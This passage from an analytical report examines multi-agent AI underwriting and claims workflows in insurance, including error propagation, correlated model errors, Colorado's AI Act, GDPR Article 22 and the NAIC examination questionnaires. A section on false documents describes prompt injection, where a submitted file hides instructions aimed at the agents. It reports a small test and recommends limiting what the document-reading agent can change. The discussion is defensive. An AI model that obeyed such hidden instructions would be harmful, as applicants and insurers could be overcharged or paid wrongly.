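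Most of the models' rule errors did not change the outcome. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of claims, compared with 97% for the experts, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. An insurer that audits only payments will therefore miss wrong intermediate judgements that still lead to a correct payment.

These figures warrant caution for two reasons. One of the tested models, GPT-5.6-sol, also wrote the claim files. The models also judged rules, broader questions and payment in separate requests, each with the full file, so a wrong rule judgement couldn't affect the next stage as it would in a real workflow. The test does show that models have trouble keeping their conclusions consistent. When the researchers changed a fact so that the answer to one of the broader questions should flip, models that had been right about the original file got the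 new version wrong 29% to 40% of the time. If someone corrects the prednisone entry, the insurer still has to check that the later steps reflect the correction.

### When agents share a model or a record

A checker from a different AI company does less to solve the problem of shared blind spots than an insurer might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models used to judge the others' answers also marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

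Voting among several models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions. Shared mistakes are only part of the reason, since the vote also counts a weak model as much as a strong one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

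When an insurer picks one of several models' answers, its accuracy can't exceed the share of cases in which at least one model is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured that limit for 67 models. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model almost always had the right answer. When some of the same science questions were asked without answer options, no model answered some of them correctly, and the usual measure of correlation between pairs of models understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Medical files don't come with answer options, so they are probably closer to the questions without them.

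Using different models doesn't help when the record itself is wrong. If a clinic had mistakenly left prednisone on the applicant's list of current medicines, even the best document reader would copy the error, and so would a second reader from another company. The premium would then be wrong even if every agent did its own task correctly.

Applicants can also meet the same error at several insurers that share tools. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told US regulators that many insurers may depend on the same models and data sources, so one weakness could affect them all at once, according to the NAIC's draft minutes. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at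 random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the gap overstates the harm. Still, someone who gets an unfair price from one insurer may not be able to avoid it by going to another.

A check is most useful when it fails in a different way from the step it checks. In the prednisone case, a fixed rule would be enough. It would send a case to a person if the file describes a treatment as long-term but the prescription history shows fewer than three purchases within a year. The applicant bought the drug once, so the rule would stop her case. It would also stop some correct cases, such as those of patients who get their medicine from a hospital, but an underwriter could review each one in a few minutes. Another inexpensive improvement is to give the checking agent the medical records as well as the reader's summary, because it can't detect errors in the summary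 from the summary alone.

A checker's confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Custers and Aslansefat calculated a confidence score from the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words, then ran their workflow on 20 datasets with deliberate faults. Depending on the model, the workflow detected 45%, 65% or 90% of the faults. The model that detected the fewest had the highest confidence, about 73%, and its score barely changed between sound and damaged data. The models were small ones that run on a local computer, so larger ones may detect more, but an insurer shouldn't assume that an agent's confidence will fall when its input is bad.

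### Do more agents help?

Teams of agents often fail more because of how they are organised than because of the model's intelligence. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of work by seven popular multi-agent systems, mostly on programming and mathematics, and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. It sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking. It also found that better design improved results with the same model. The checks were often superficial. One checking agent confirmed that a chess program would compile but not that it followed the rules of chess. The checking agent in the life insurance example has the same fault, since it verifies that the premium follows from the file but doesn't check whether the file is right. The study used older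 models, but better models won't fix a checker that receives the wrong documents.

Whether to use a team of agents depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinating agent solved 63% of tasks, against 35% for a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, those teams solved 28%, against 57% for a single agent. Underwriting includes both kinds of work. Agents can look up driving records and prescriptions in parallel, but the price depends on the score, which depends on the facts, so splitting those steps among agents gains nothing.

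In the study, teams amplified errors 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, but only 4.4 times when one agent coordinated the others. These figures estimate the extra computing work that failures between agents caused. The number of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. A single agent succeeded on 47% of all tasks, uncoordinated teams on 37%, and teams with a coordinating agent on 46%, though the coordinated teams took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent.

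So with a coordinating agent, teams performed about as well as one agent working alone. This need not conflict with Roy and Singh's result, because their critic reviewed all the work instead of taking a share of it, and nearly doubled the model cost. Kim, Gu and colleagues kept budgets equal. For insurers, using extra computing for checks looks more promising than dividing a fixed amount among more agents.

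A coordinating agent did clearly reduce one kind of error, called context omission in the study, from 24% of cases when agents worked separately to 8%. In this error, an agent fails to use a fact that the team has already established, much as the reader's summary left out the length of the prednisone course that was in the records.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false statement as an infection spreading through a team of agents. The error grows when β × ρ is greater than δ, where β is how readily an agent accepts a false statement from another, ρ measures how closely the agents are connected, and δ is the rate at which they drop false statements they have already accepted. In some of the arrangements tested, δ was close to zero, so an error that entered the team stayed there. An insurer can raise δ by making agents recheck the source documents, whatever the structure of the team.

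Agents can also make one another overconfident. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which a chain of agents reached a confident probability because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents that criticised each other's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

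### False documents and hidden instructions

Applicants and claimants sometimes deliberately submit false documents, which can pass through a workflow of agents in much the same way as a clinic's clerical error. Once the document reader has recorded a forged invoice as an ordinary entry in the file, nothing in that entry shows the later agents that the invoice was forged.

A critic agent can catch a false statement when another document in the file contradicts it. One of the restaurants in Roy and Singh's cases stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent alone recommended standard terms, while the critic spotted the discrepancy. In 30 tests with deliberately inconsistent files, the agent alone noticed the problem in 13 and the agent with a critic in 27. This check doesn't work if all the documents support the same lie, so the insurer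 then needs a source that the applicant doesn't control.

A newer risk is prompt injection, in which a submitted file contains instructions aimed at the software, in text that a person might not notice. A language model receives the file and its own instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow the file's instructions instead. In 15 attempts, Roy and Singh's system never obeyed such instructions, with or without the critic. But 15 attempts is a small test. If these attacks succeeded 18% of the time, about one such test in twenty would still show no successes. Real attackers can also keep trying until an attack works.

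No model is certain to resist an attack, so it is safer to limit what a successful one can do. The document reader handles text from strangers, so it shouldn't have a login that can change a price, approve a claim or send money. Its output should go into fixed fields, such as a drug name, a dose and a date, which leave much less room than a free-text summary for an instruction to reach the next agent.

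## When an agent's output counts as a decision in law

In the life insurance example, four of the seven parts helped turn a ten-day prescription into a $1,200 premium, and an underwriter may have clicked "approve" at the end. The applicant's legal rights can depend on which of these steps counts as the decision. Colorado's test is whether a system's output influenced the decision. The European Union's test is whether software made the decision without real human involvement, though the EU's highest court has held that a score can itself be the decision when a company relies on it heavily.

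### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). It would have required suppliers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care. The legislature postponed the Act, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

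The new Act is narrower and omits the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). It mostly requires deployers to inform people, especially after an adverse outcome, and lets consumers ask for wrong data to be corrected and for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

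### Most insurers are exempt in practice

The Act covers insurance by name, including underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims. But it treats an insurer as compliant "in the practice of insurance" if the insurer is subject to section 10-3-1104.9 of Colorado's insurance law. That 2021 section bans unfair discrimination through external consumer data and the models that use it, and it applies to most personal insurance. A Colorado life insurer that overcharged the applicant in the example would therefore owe her none of the Act's disclosures, and she couldn't use the Act to demand a correction or a human review.

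Automatic compliance also applies more widely than the detailed insurance rules. Colorado's main regulation on insurers' AI governance covers life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans, according to Insure Reinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). Home insurance is not on that list, but a home insurer is subject to section 10-3-1104.9, so it seems to be exempt from the Act's duties without having to follow the governance regulation.

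The legislature gave the insurance commissioner a way to narrow this gap. A new paragraph in section 10-3-1104.9, in force since the governor signed the Act, allows but does not require the commissioner to write rules on the notices and disclosures that insurers give consumers. The paragraph does not mention correction or human review.

Insurers not covered by section 10-3-1104.9, such as title insurers, must give the Act's disclosures after an adverse outcome. Every insurer must also follow the Act when it uses covered ADMT to hire staff. Health insurers have a further exemption because, except in employment decisions, most of the Act does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

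The Act's definitions are still useful for insurance because the commissioner could borrow them for new notice rules, and few other American laws go into as much detail about when software takes part in a decision. The rest of this analysis applies them as if insurers were not exempt.

### What "materially influence" means

The Act defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) broadly, as technology that processes personal data and produces output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that a tool can therefore qualify as ADMT without deciding anything on its own. What the Act covers is limited mainly by two other definitions.

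A consequential decision is one that relates to a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in a covered area such as insurance. A decision about price or terms also counts if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. In the prednisone case, if the applicant can afford $1,200 and buys the policy anyway, the insurer could argue that a price 50% too high did not limit her access. It would have much less room to argue that if it had refused to insure her.

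An output materially influences such a decision if it is more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking, recommending or narrowing the options. This is a higher bar than in the 2024 Act, under which a system only had to assist a decision and be capable of altering it, as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains.

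The exclusions matter most for a workflow of agents:

- Summarising: a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review is not ADMT. Using ADMT to summarise for human review is also excluded, provided that it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.
- Routing: administrative routing, customer service triage, workflow management and the communication of decisions are excluded if they don't materially influence eligibility, price or access.
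- Narrow data processing: this is excluded if it generates no prediction or inference about a consumer and doesn't materially influence the decision or the process.
- Fraud prevention: the Act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", with no condition about influence.

The summarising exclusion refers to information for "human review of administrative processing". Read literally, that would cover very little, and the legislature probably meant "human review or administrative processing".

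### The attorney general's two drafts

The Act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" by rule. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which accompanied the draft rules of 11 August, offered two versions, labelled Standard 1 and Standard 2, and asked the public to choose. One is stricter than the other.

Both versions start by presuming that an output is a material influence if it is a score, recommendation or other inference about the person, if the decision-maker reviews it or it screens what the decision-maker sees, and if the final decision is consistent with it. The insurer can then try to prove otherwise.

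The strict and lenient versions differ on what the insurer has to prove. Under the strict version, a factor is negligible only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it isn't negligible just because other factors mattered more. Good evidence that a score was negligible would be that the underwriter recorded a judgement before seeing the score, never saw the score, or decided against it. Under the lenient version, a factor is negligible unless it was substantial. The insurer can show that the underwriter independently reviewed other substantial information that supports the outcome, knew the subject and had authority to decide.

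Suppose an underwriter sees a score of 150%, reads eighty pages of medical records and agrees with the score. Under the lenient version, the insurer can probably show that the score's role was negligible. Under the strict version, it will struggle to do so, because the underwriter saw the score first and nobody can tell how much it shaped what she noticed in the records. A cautious insurer would have her write down a rating before she sees the score. This takes little time and also lets the insurer measure how often its underwriters and its model disagree.

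The lenient version is likely but not certain to become the rule. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that the interim draft of 6 October adopted it. That draft also accepts consistently applied cut-offs, an idea from the strict version, as evidence against material influence. The securities industry association SIFMA (2026) had also asked for the lenient version. The attorney general held a public hearing on 26 October and must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027. Crenshaw expected them only shortly before that date.

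Crenshaw objects to the presumption itself, because it treats agreement between a person and a system as evidence that the system influenced the person. He has a point, since a competent underwriter will agree with an accurate score in most files even if she ignores it, so the presumption will usually arise. But the insurer can rebut it, and only the insurer knows what its underwriter read and when. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what was in the underwriter's mind.

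The choice also brings Colorado closer to California, whose rules on automated decisions start on the same day but don't list insurance among the decisions they cover. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and can change the decision. Colorado's lenient version has nearly the same conditions. The main remaining difference is Colorado's presumption, which makes the insurer prove that the person met them.

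### The EU: Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

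The rules are stricter for health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards. The prednisone applicant's prescriptions are health data, so an EU life insurer that wanted to rate her with no underwriter involved would normally need her explicit consent.

If a person only clicks "approve" on an agent's output, the decision still counts as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

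The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret and said its clients made the lending decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the lender's action counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated it.

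The Court didn't say how strong the reliance must be. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the Court gave no percentage, so an insurer whose underwriters follow a score 80% of the time can't be sure whether the score counts as a decision. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance either, for the reason Crenshaw gives about Colorado. A better test would be to count how often underwriters noticed when the score was wrong.

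National law can add exceptions. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows fully automated decisions on benefits under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the customer's request. Software that pays a claim in full therefore carries much less legal risk than software that refuses one. Allianz's pet claims system, which sends uncertain cases to a person, fits that pattern.

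In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for insurers to rely on the contract exception. The proposal does not redefine "decision", so the SCHUFA reasoning would still apply. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on the proposal before it could become law.

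### Both tests applied to the life insurance workflow

Suppose that the underwriter approves the $1,200 offer after reading only the summary and the score. The likely results for each part, without Colorado's exemption for insurers, are:

| Part | Colorado's Act | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Outside if it only orders the steps; possibly inside if it chooses which cases a person sees | Not a decision if it only orders the steps |
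| Document reader | Outside if it copies facts for a person; inside when it infers "long-term" | Unsettled; probably one step in a larger decision |
| Data gatherer | Outside if it only fetches records | Not a decision |
| Risk scorer | Inside | Probably a decision, as in SCHUFA |
| Pricing step | Disputed | Carries out the scorer's result |
| Checking agent | Inside if its approval works as a recommendation | A decision if its approval sends the offer without a person |
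| Letter writer | Outside; it communicates a decision | Not a decision |

The risk scorer is the easy case. It scores the applicant, the underwriter sees the score, and the offer is consistent with it. The underwriter has read no medical records, so the insurer has little evidence to rebut the presumption under either version of Colorado's rules. Under Article 22, her approval looks like the token gesture the guidelines warn about.

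The document reader is harder to classify, and it matters more because the original mistake happened there. The draft rules define "other inference" as any opinion, characterization or non-objective conclusion that the ADMT reaches. If the reader had copied out "ten days", it would have extracted a fact, but it wrote "long-term", a conclusion about the applicant that the records didn't state. The Act can therefore cover the same agent on one file but not on another, depending on whether it guessed, and the insurer may not know whether it did. Insurers would be sensible to treat any agent that fills gaps in the records as covered.

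The pricing step uses personal data to produce a price, which fits the definition of ADMT, but the Act excludes "calculators" without defining the term. Crenshaw wants the attorney general to confirm that tools applying preset human criteria are not covered ADMT. Whether the pricing step is covered makes little difference to the applicant, because the score it relies on is covered either way.

### A fraud flag that leads to a denied claim

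Suppose the homeowner with hail damage claims $18,000 and an agent flags the claim as suspicious. If software denies the claim based on the flag, Article 22 clearly applies, because the homeowner loses a payment that the contract may entitle them to. Germany's insurance exception wouldn't help the insurer, since it denied the claim.

Whether Colorado's Act covers the denial depends on how the fraud-prevention exclusion is read. On a broad reading, anything connected with a fraud tool falls outside the Act, including the denial. The exclusions for summarising and routing apply only if the tool doesn't materially influence the outcome, but the legislature put no such condition on fraud prevention. On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers the screening but not the denial, which is a decision about a claim like any other. The Act also exempts companies from disclosures that would compromise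 legally required fraud-prevention programmes, and that exemption would cover fewer cases if the broad reading were right.

The narrow reading makes more sense, because under the broad one an insurer could take any denial outside the Act by first running it through a fraud model. But the text doesn't rule out the broad reading, and an insurer's lawyers would argue for it.

If the flag only sends the file to an investigator, who inspects the roof and finds old damage, Article 22 doesn't apply to the denial, because a person established the facts. In Colorado the presumption might still arise, since the flag is consistent with the denial, but the inspection would be strong evidence against it. SIFMA wants the rules to state that automatically sorting cases for human review is not a material influence.

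An agent that sorts claims for investigation can change outcomes even when every investigator is fair. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 claims, 50 of them dishonest, and an agent with no real ability to spot fraud flags 100 claims in one town and 200 in the other. If investigators always judge the flagged claims correctly, they will catch about 5 dishonest claims in the first town and 10 in the second. Each denial is correct, but the agent has decided that the second town gets twice the scrutiny, and more honest claimants there wait longer for their money.

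### Can an insurer escape by splitting the process?

An insurer could try to design a workflow so that it can argue that each part falls outside the rules, because the reader summarises, the coordinator routes, the fraud agent prevents fraud, the pricing step calculates, and a person makes the decision. Kara Williams, counsel at the consumer organisation EPIC, raised a related concern about the draft rules as a whole, testifying at the October hearing that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

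Splitting a fully automated workflow into parts doesn't keep it outside the law in either place. Some part has to turn facts about the applicant into a conclusion, and in Colorado that part produces a score, recommendation or inference, which the summarising and routing exclusions don't cover. A summary that goes straight to another program is not "for human review" either. The Act's definition of a developer also includes companies that build a component for use in covered ADMT, so a system can have components, which supports treating the seven parts as one technology.

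In the EU's SCHUFA case, one company scored a loan applicant and another refused the loan. The Court of Justice held that Article 22 of the GDPR applied despite this split. An insurer that splits the work among its own agents has a weaker argument for avoiding Article 22 than SCHUFA did.

The trick works better when a person approves the result, and the lenient draft leaves a loophole there. To rebut the presumption, the insurer must show that the underwriter reviewed substantial information "other than the ADMT output". But under both drafts, a tool used solely to summarise is not ADMT, so its summary is not ADMT output and an insurer could claim that it is the other information. The underwriter would read one agent's summary and another agent's score, see that they agree, and approve. She would appear to have done an independent review, even though the summary and the score came from the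 same file entries.

The insurer would still have to argue that the underwriter's review was independent and that the reader only summarised. That argument should fail for the "long-term" entry, because the reader drew a conclusion. The argument is stronger if the summary only leaves something out. A summary that listed the drug, dose and start date but not the length of the course would contain no inference, but it could still lead the underwriter to the wrong premium.

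The attorney general could close most of the loophole by requiring the other information to be primary evidence, such as the medical records themselves. The strict draft already includes, as a factor, whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence, and the Act's definition of meaningful human review also uses the phrase "primary evidence". The EU guidelines come close to this rule because they state that a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, so reading only a summary isn't enough.

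## How US state regulators examine insurers' AI

Few US states have a statute on AI in underwriting or pricing, so the official most likely to review the life insurer's workflow is an examiner who enforces older insurance laws. In a market conduct examination, state examiners check how a company treats its customers, often by pulling a sample of files. In a financial examination, they check whether it can pay its claims. Since 2023 the NAIC has been working out what examiners should ask about AI in both kinds of examination.

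### The 2023 model bulletin

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI systems. A bulletin is a notice in which a state's insurance commissioner explains how existing law applies to a particular subject. The model bulletin has no authority, according to Hilton's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026), so each commissioner decides whether to issue it. By April 2026 about half of the states had adopted it in full or in part, and several others were considering something similar.

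Even in those states, an insurer doesn't break the law just by ignoring the bulletin. The regulator has to show a violation of the underlying statutes, such as those on unfair trade practices, claims settlement and rating. The bulletin's central term, "adverse consumer outcome", also depends on existing law, since it means a decision by an AI system that harms a consumer in a way that violates the insurance standards the state enforces. The NAIC deliberately left "bias" and "harm" undefined.

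The applicant with the ten-day prednisone prescription shows why that definition matters. She pays $1,200 a year while other people with the same life expectancy pay $800, and state laws generally forbid life insurers to charge such people differently. But the NAIC's model law on unfair trade practices covers only violations that an insurer commits in conscious disregard of the law or often enough to make them a general business practice. One misread file probably meets neither condition. If the document reader recorded short courses of medicine as long ones every week, the insurer could be covered because of the frequency alone, even if no employee knew.

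In the bulletin, regulators mainly expect insurers to have a written program for the responsible use of AI, called an AIS Program. It should cover general guidelines, governance, risk management with internal controls, and oversight of systems and data from other companies. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it, and it should be proportionate to how much the insurer relies on AI. In an examination, the regulator may ask for the program, a list of the AI systems in use, records of how the insurer tested and monitors them, and its contracts with suppliers. An insurer may also use other means to show that it complies with the law.

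Examiners had a list of topics but no standard way to ask about them. The NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group spent most of its March 2026 meeting on how to put the bulletin into practice, according to Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026). Staff presented a possible scale of four risk levels, from low to unacceptable, and "model cards", which describe how an insurer built a model, what data it uses and what risks it poses.

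### The supplement, exhibit by exhibit

The working group's main product is a set of questionnaires, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Examiners would use it to supplement their existing handbooks. The NAIC put version 5.0 out for comment in September 2026. Regulators may use all, some or none of its four exhibits, A to D, and may change the questions. They would normally start with Exhibit A and go further only if the answers give them a reason to.

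**Exhibit A** consists mainly of counts. For each of 13 functions, including underwriting, ratemaking, claims and fraud, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and how many it introduced recently. It also reports how many models have "direct consumer impact" and how many have "material financial impact". Each count has separate columns for generalized linear models, generative and agentic models, and everything else.

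A model has direct consumer impact if its output could affect the final outcome and it either automates the decision or suggests an answer to the person who decides. The definition seems to exclude a system that only "supports" the decision by providing information.

A second part of Exhibit A requires the insurer to list each model with its use, the wider process it belongs to, its effect on consumers and finances, and its "inherent risk", meaning its risk before any controls.

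**Exhibit B** covers the insurer's written AI program, and regulators can choose between two forms. One is a checklist in which the insurer gives the document and page number where its program addresses each of 16 topics, such as tracking complaints about AI or training employees. The checklist is quick to complete and easy to verify, but it shows only that a policy exists.

The narrative form is more useful for examining AI agents. In it, the insurer explains how it assesses a system's autonomy and whether the system's actions can be undone. For systems that affect consumers directly, the insurer must also say whether a human is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it reduced staff when it introduced the system.

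Regulators can use an insurer's answer about staffing to check its answer about human review. If 20 underwriters approve 200 applications in an eight-hour day, each has 48 minutes per file. If the insurer cuts the team to five and the number of applications stays the same, each has 12 minutes, which is too little time to read eighty pages of medical records.

**Exhibit C** has 15 questions about each high-risk model. They cover its version, who built it, whether the insurer can modify it, its limitations, how and when the insurer last tested it, and any action regulators have taken over it. The insurer sets the criteria for high risk, but regulators can compare its choices with the inventory.

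**Exhibit D** lists 24 types of data, from aerial images and driving behaviour to medical records, social media and voice analysis. The insurer says which types each model uses and whether the data came from its own records or from a supplier.

### What the life insurer would hand over

If a state examined the life insurer's underwriting, the company would first have to decide which of the seven parts to count. The draft's definitions give these likely answers:

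| Part | Likely entry in Exhibit A | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Uncertain | It may only order the steps; a fixed program isn't a model at all |
| Document reader | Uncertain | It provides information, but that information changed the premium |
| Data gatherer | None, if it is a script | A script doesn't learn from data |
| Risk scorer | One generalized linear model or other model | Its score sets the premium |
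| Pricing step | None | Fixed rules don't learn from data |
| Checking agent | One generative or agentic model | It recommends approval |
| Letter writer | Uncertain | The applicant sees its output, but it doesn't decide anything |

The insurer would find Exhibit C easy to complete for the risk scorer, because life insurers have long compared the deaths a model predicts with the deaths that occur. For the document reader, good evidence would be its error rate for each field on a few hundred sets of medical records that people had read independently. The results should show what the document reader does when a duration is missing, since that was the original mistake. The insurer should also be able to say when the supplier last changed the underlying model and whether it repeated the test afterwards.

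Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the working group that, to be convinced, he would look for a pattern of evidence rather than one document. He said the insurer should be able to show what it did when monitoring found a problem, and give an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to change. For agents, he also wanted proof that the insurer had tested their permissions.

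The life insurer could meet much of that standard with the action log of one corrected case, showing the wrong entry, who spotted it and the recalculated premium. An insurer that has processed 50,000 applications and can't produce such a case almost certainly has a review step that does very little. The life insurer could also show that the document reader's login can't change a price by attempting a change with that login.

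### Why counting models can miss the risk

Two life insurers can enter the same numbers in Exhibit A even if an AI error is far more likely to affect customers at one than at the other. Suppose both use the same risk scorer and language models. At the first, the agents pass results to each other and the underwriter sees only a summary, while at the second, each tool works separately and underwriters read the medical records themselves. A misread prescription is far more likely to affect a customer at the first insurer.

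The model count can even fall as the risk rises. The draft defines a model partly by its training data and learned parameters, so an insurer could report one model instead of two if its document reader and checking agent run on the same language model. But a checker that uses the same model as the reader is more likely to make the same mistakes.

Testing each model separately, as in Exhibit C, has a similar weakness, because error rates that look acceptable at each step can add up. In the earlier calculation, five steps that were each right 98% of the time produced a mistake in nearly 10% of applications before any checking. Examiners who sample finished files usually treat an error rate above 10%, or 7% for claims, as a sign of a general business practice, so this insurer would be just under the 10% threshold.

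Exhibit D doesn't show the connections between models either. The insurer could list the risk scorer's medical data as coming from its own records, and the regulator wouldn't learn from that entry that a language model wrote those records. Under the instructions, insurers also leave a row blank if they didn't use that type of data to develop the model. Because a supplier trained the document reader, the insurer could, on a literal reading, leave its medical data row blank even though it reads mostly medical data.

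Some of the questions help. The inventory lists the wider process each model belongs to, and the narrative form covers how the insurer finds errors. Eric Ellsworth, of the consumer organisation Consumers' Checkbook, wanted more on what happens when a model fails. According to Hilton, he asked for a clear way to return control from the model to a person, saying that customers otherwise face a "nobody's home problem".

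People in the industry have also told regulators to look beyond single models. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft said that insurers must govern all their connected systems and the data in them, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). Microsoft sells such systems. Imsirovic, who doesn't, also took a broad view, counting the prompt, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions as possible parts of an AI system.

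Regulators could fix much of this by adding a column to the inventory that lists which other models' outputs each model uses. The life insurer would need to fill in only a handful of cells, and an examiner could use them to map the whole chain of models. A test of finished decisions would also be useful. An experienced underwriter could re-price 200 completed applications from the original records and compare the premiums. The sample would usually contain between 12 and 28 errors if 10% of decisions were wrong, but rarely more than eight if 2% were.

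### Financial definitions for consumer harm

The draft takes its definitions of inherent risk and materiality from the handbook for financial examinations. Inherent risk is the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting" before controls are taken into account. Materiality is the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position.

These definitions suit a financial examination but are poorly suited to assessing consumer harm. If the document reader's mistakes caused a life insurer with $5 billion in premium income to overcharge 5,000 customers by $400 a year, the total would be $2 million, or 0.04% of that income. The insurer would gain from the overcharges until someone found them. An insurer that applied the definitions literally could class the document reader as low-risk and never describe it in Exhibit C.

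Regulators don't intend that, since Exhibit C names models that could cause adverse consumer outcomes. But version 5.0 also dropped the term "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers" from its definitions after the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, pointed out that no exhibit used it. Removing an unused definition was reasonable, but adding a question that used the term would have been better.

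### The 2026 pilot

Twelve states have tested the questionnaires since March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The NAIC (2026) planned for their regulators to meet monthly until September, but they met nearly every week. Some states used the questions in market conduct or financial examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent them to insurers as a separate inquiry. Each state could add or change questions.

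That flexibility helped regulators find unclear wording, which led the NAIC to rewrite much of the form. It also makes answers from different states hard to compare. The pilot tested the questions, so it provides little evidence of whether insurers' AI works well. It was also small. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said in December 2025 that ten insurers would take part.

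Before the pilot began, trade groups objected that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for the companies they chose, and that it had no fixed end. Insurers also worried about confidentiality when a state asked questions outside a formal examination. The regulators replied that they would use their existing legal powers to protect the answers, and under version 5.0 they are to cite those powers in each request. Lawyers still told clients to be careful. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to treat a request as a chance to shape the rules and as an early examination that may affect how closely regulators look at them later.

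ACLI wanted regulators to separate the questions for market conduct examinations from those for financial examinations, because the two have different legal powers and aims. Regulators had already discussed this in December 2025, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Matthew Gendron of Rhode Island said that financial risk was inextricably linked to potential consumer harm. Miguel Romero, of the NAIC's staff, said that states lacked the resources for two tools and might split the tool later. Gendron is right that widespread overcharging can become a financial problem through refunds and lawsuits, but the $2 million overcharge example shows that one set of definitions doesn't work for both kinds of examination.

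Version 5.0 includes some of the changes ACLI requested in its July 2026 letter. The NAIC added a definition of an AI model, dropped the rows for legal work and for the people who sell policies, and narrowed the "other" category in nearly the words ACLI had proposed. It refused to delete Exhibit D, which ACLI called burdensome and of little value, or to limit it to high-risk systems. It also didn't adopt ACLI's definition of consumer impact, which would have covered only decisions that "directly and adversely" affect someone.

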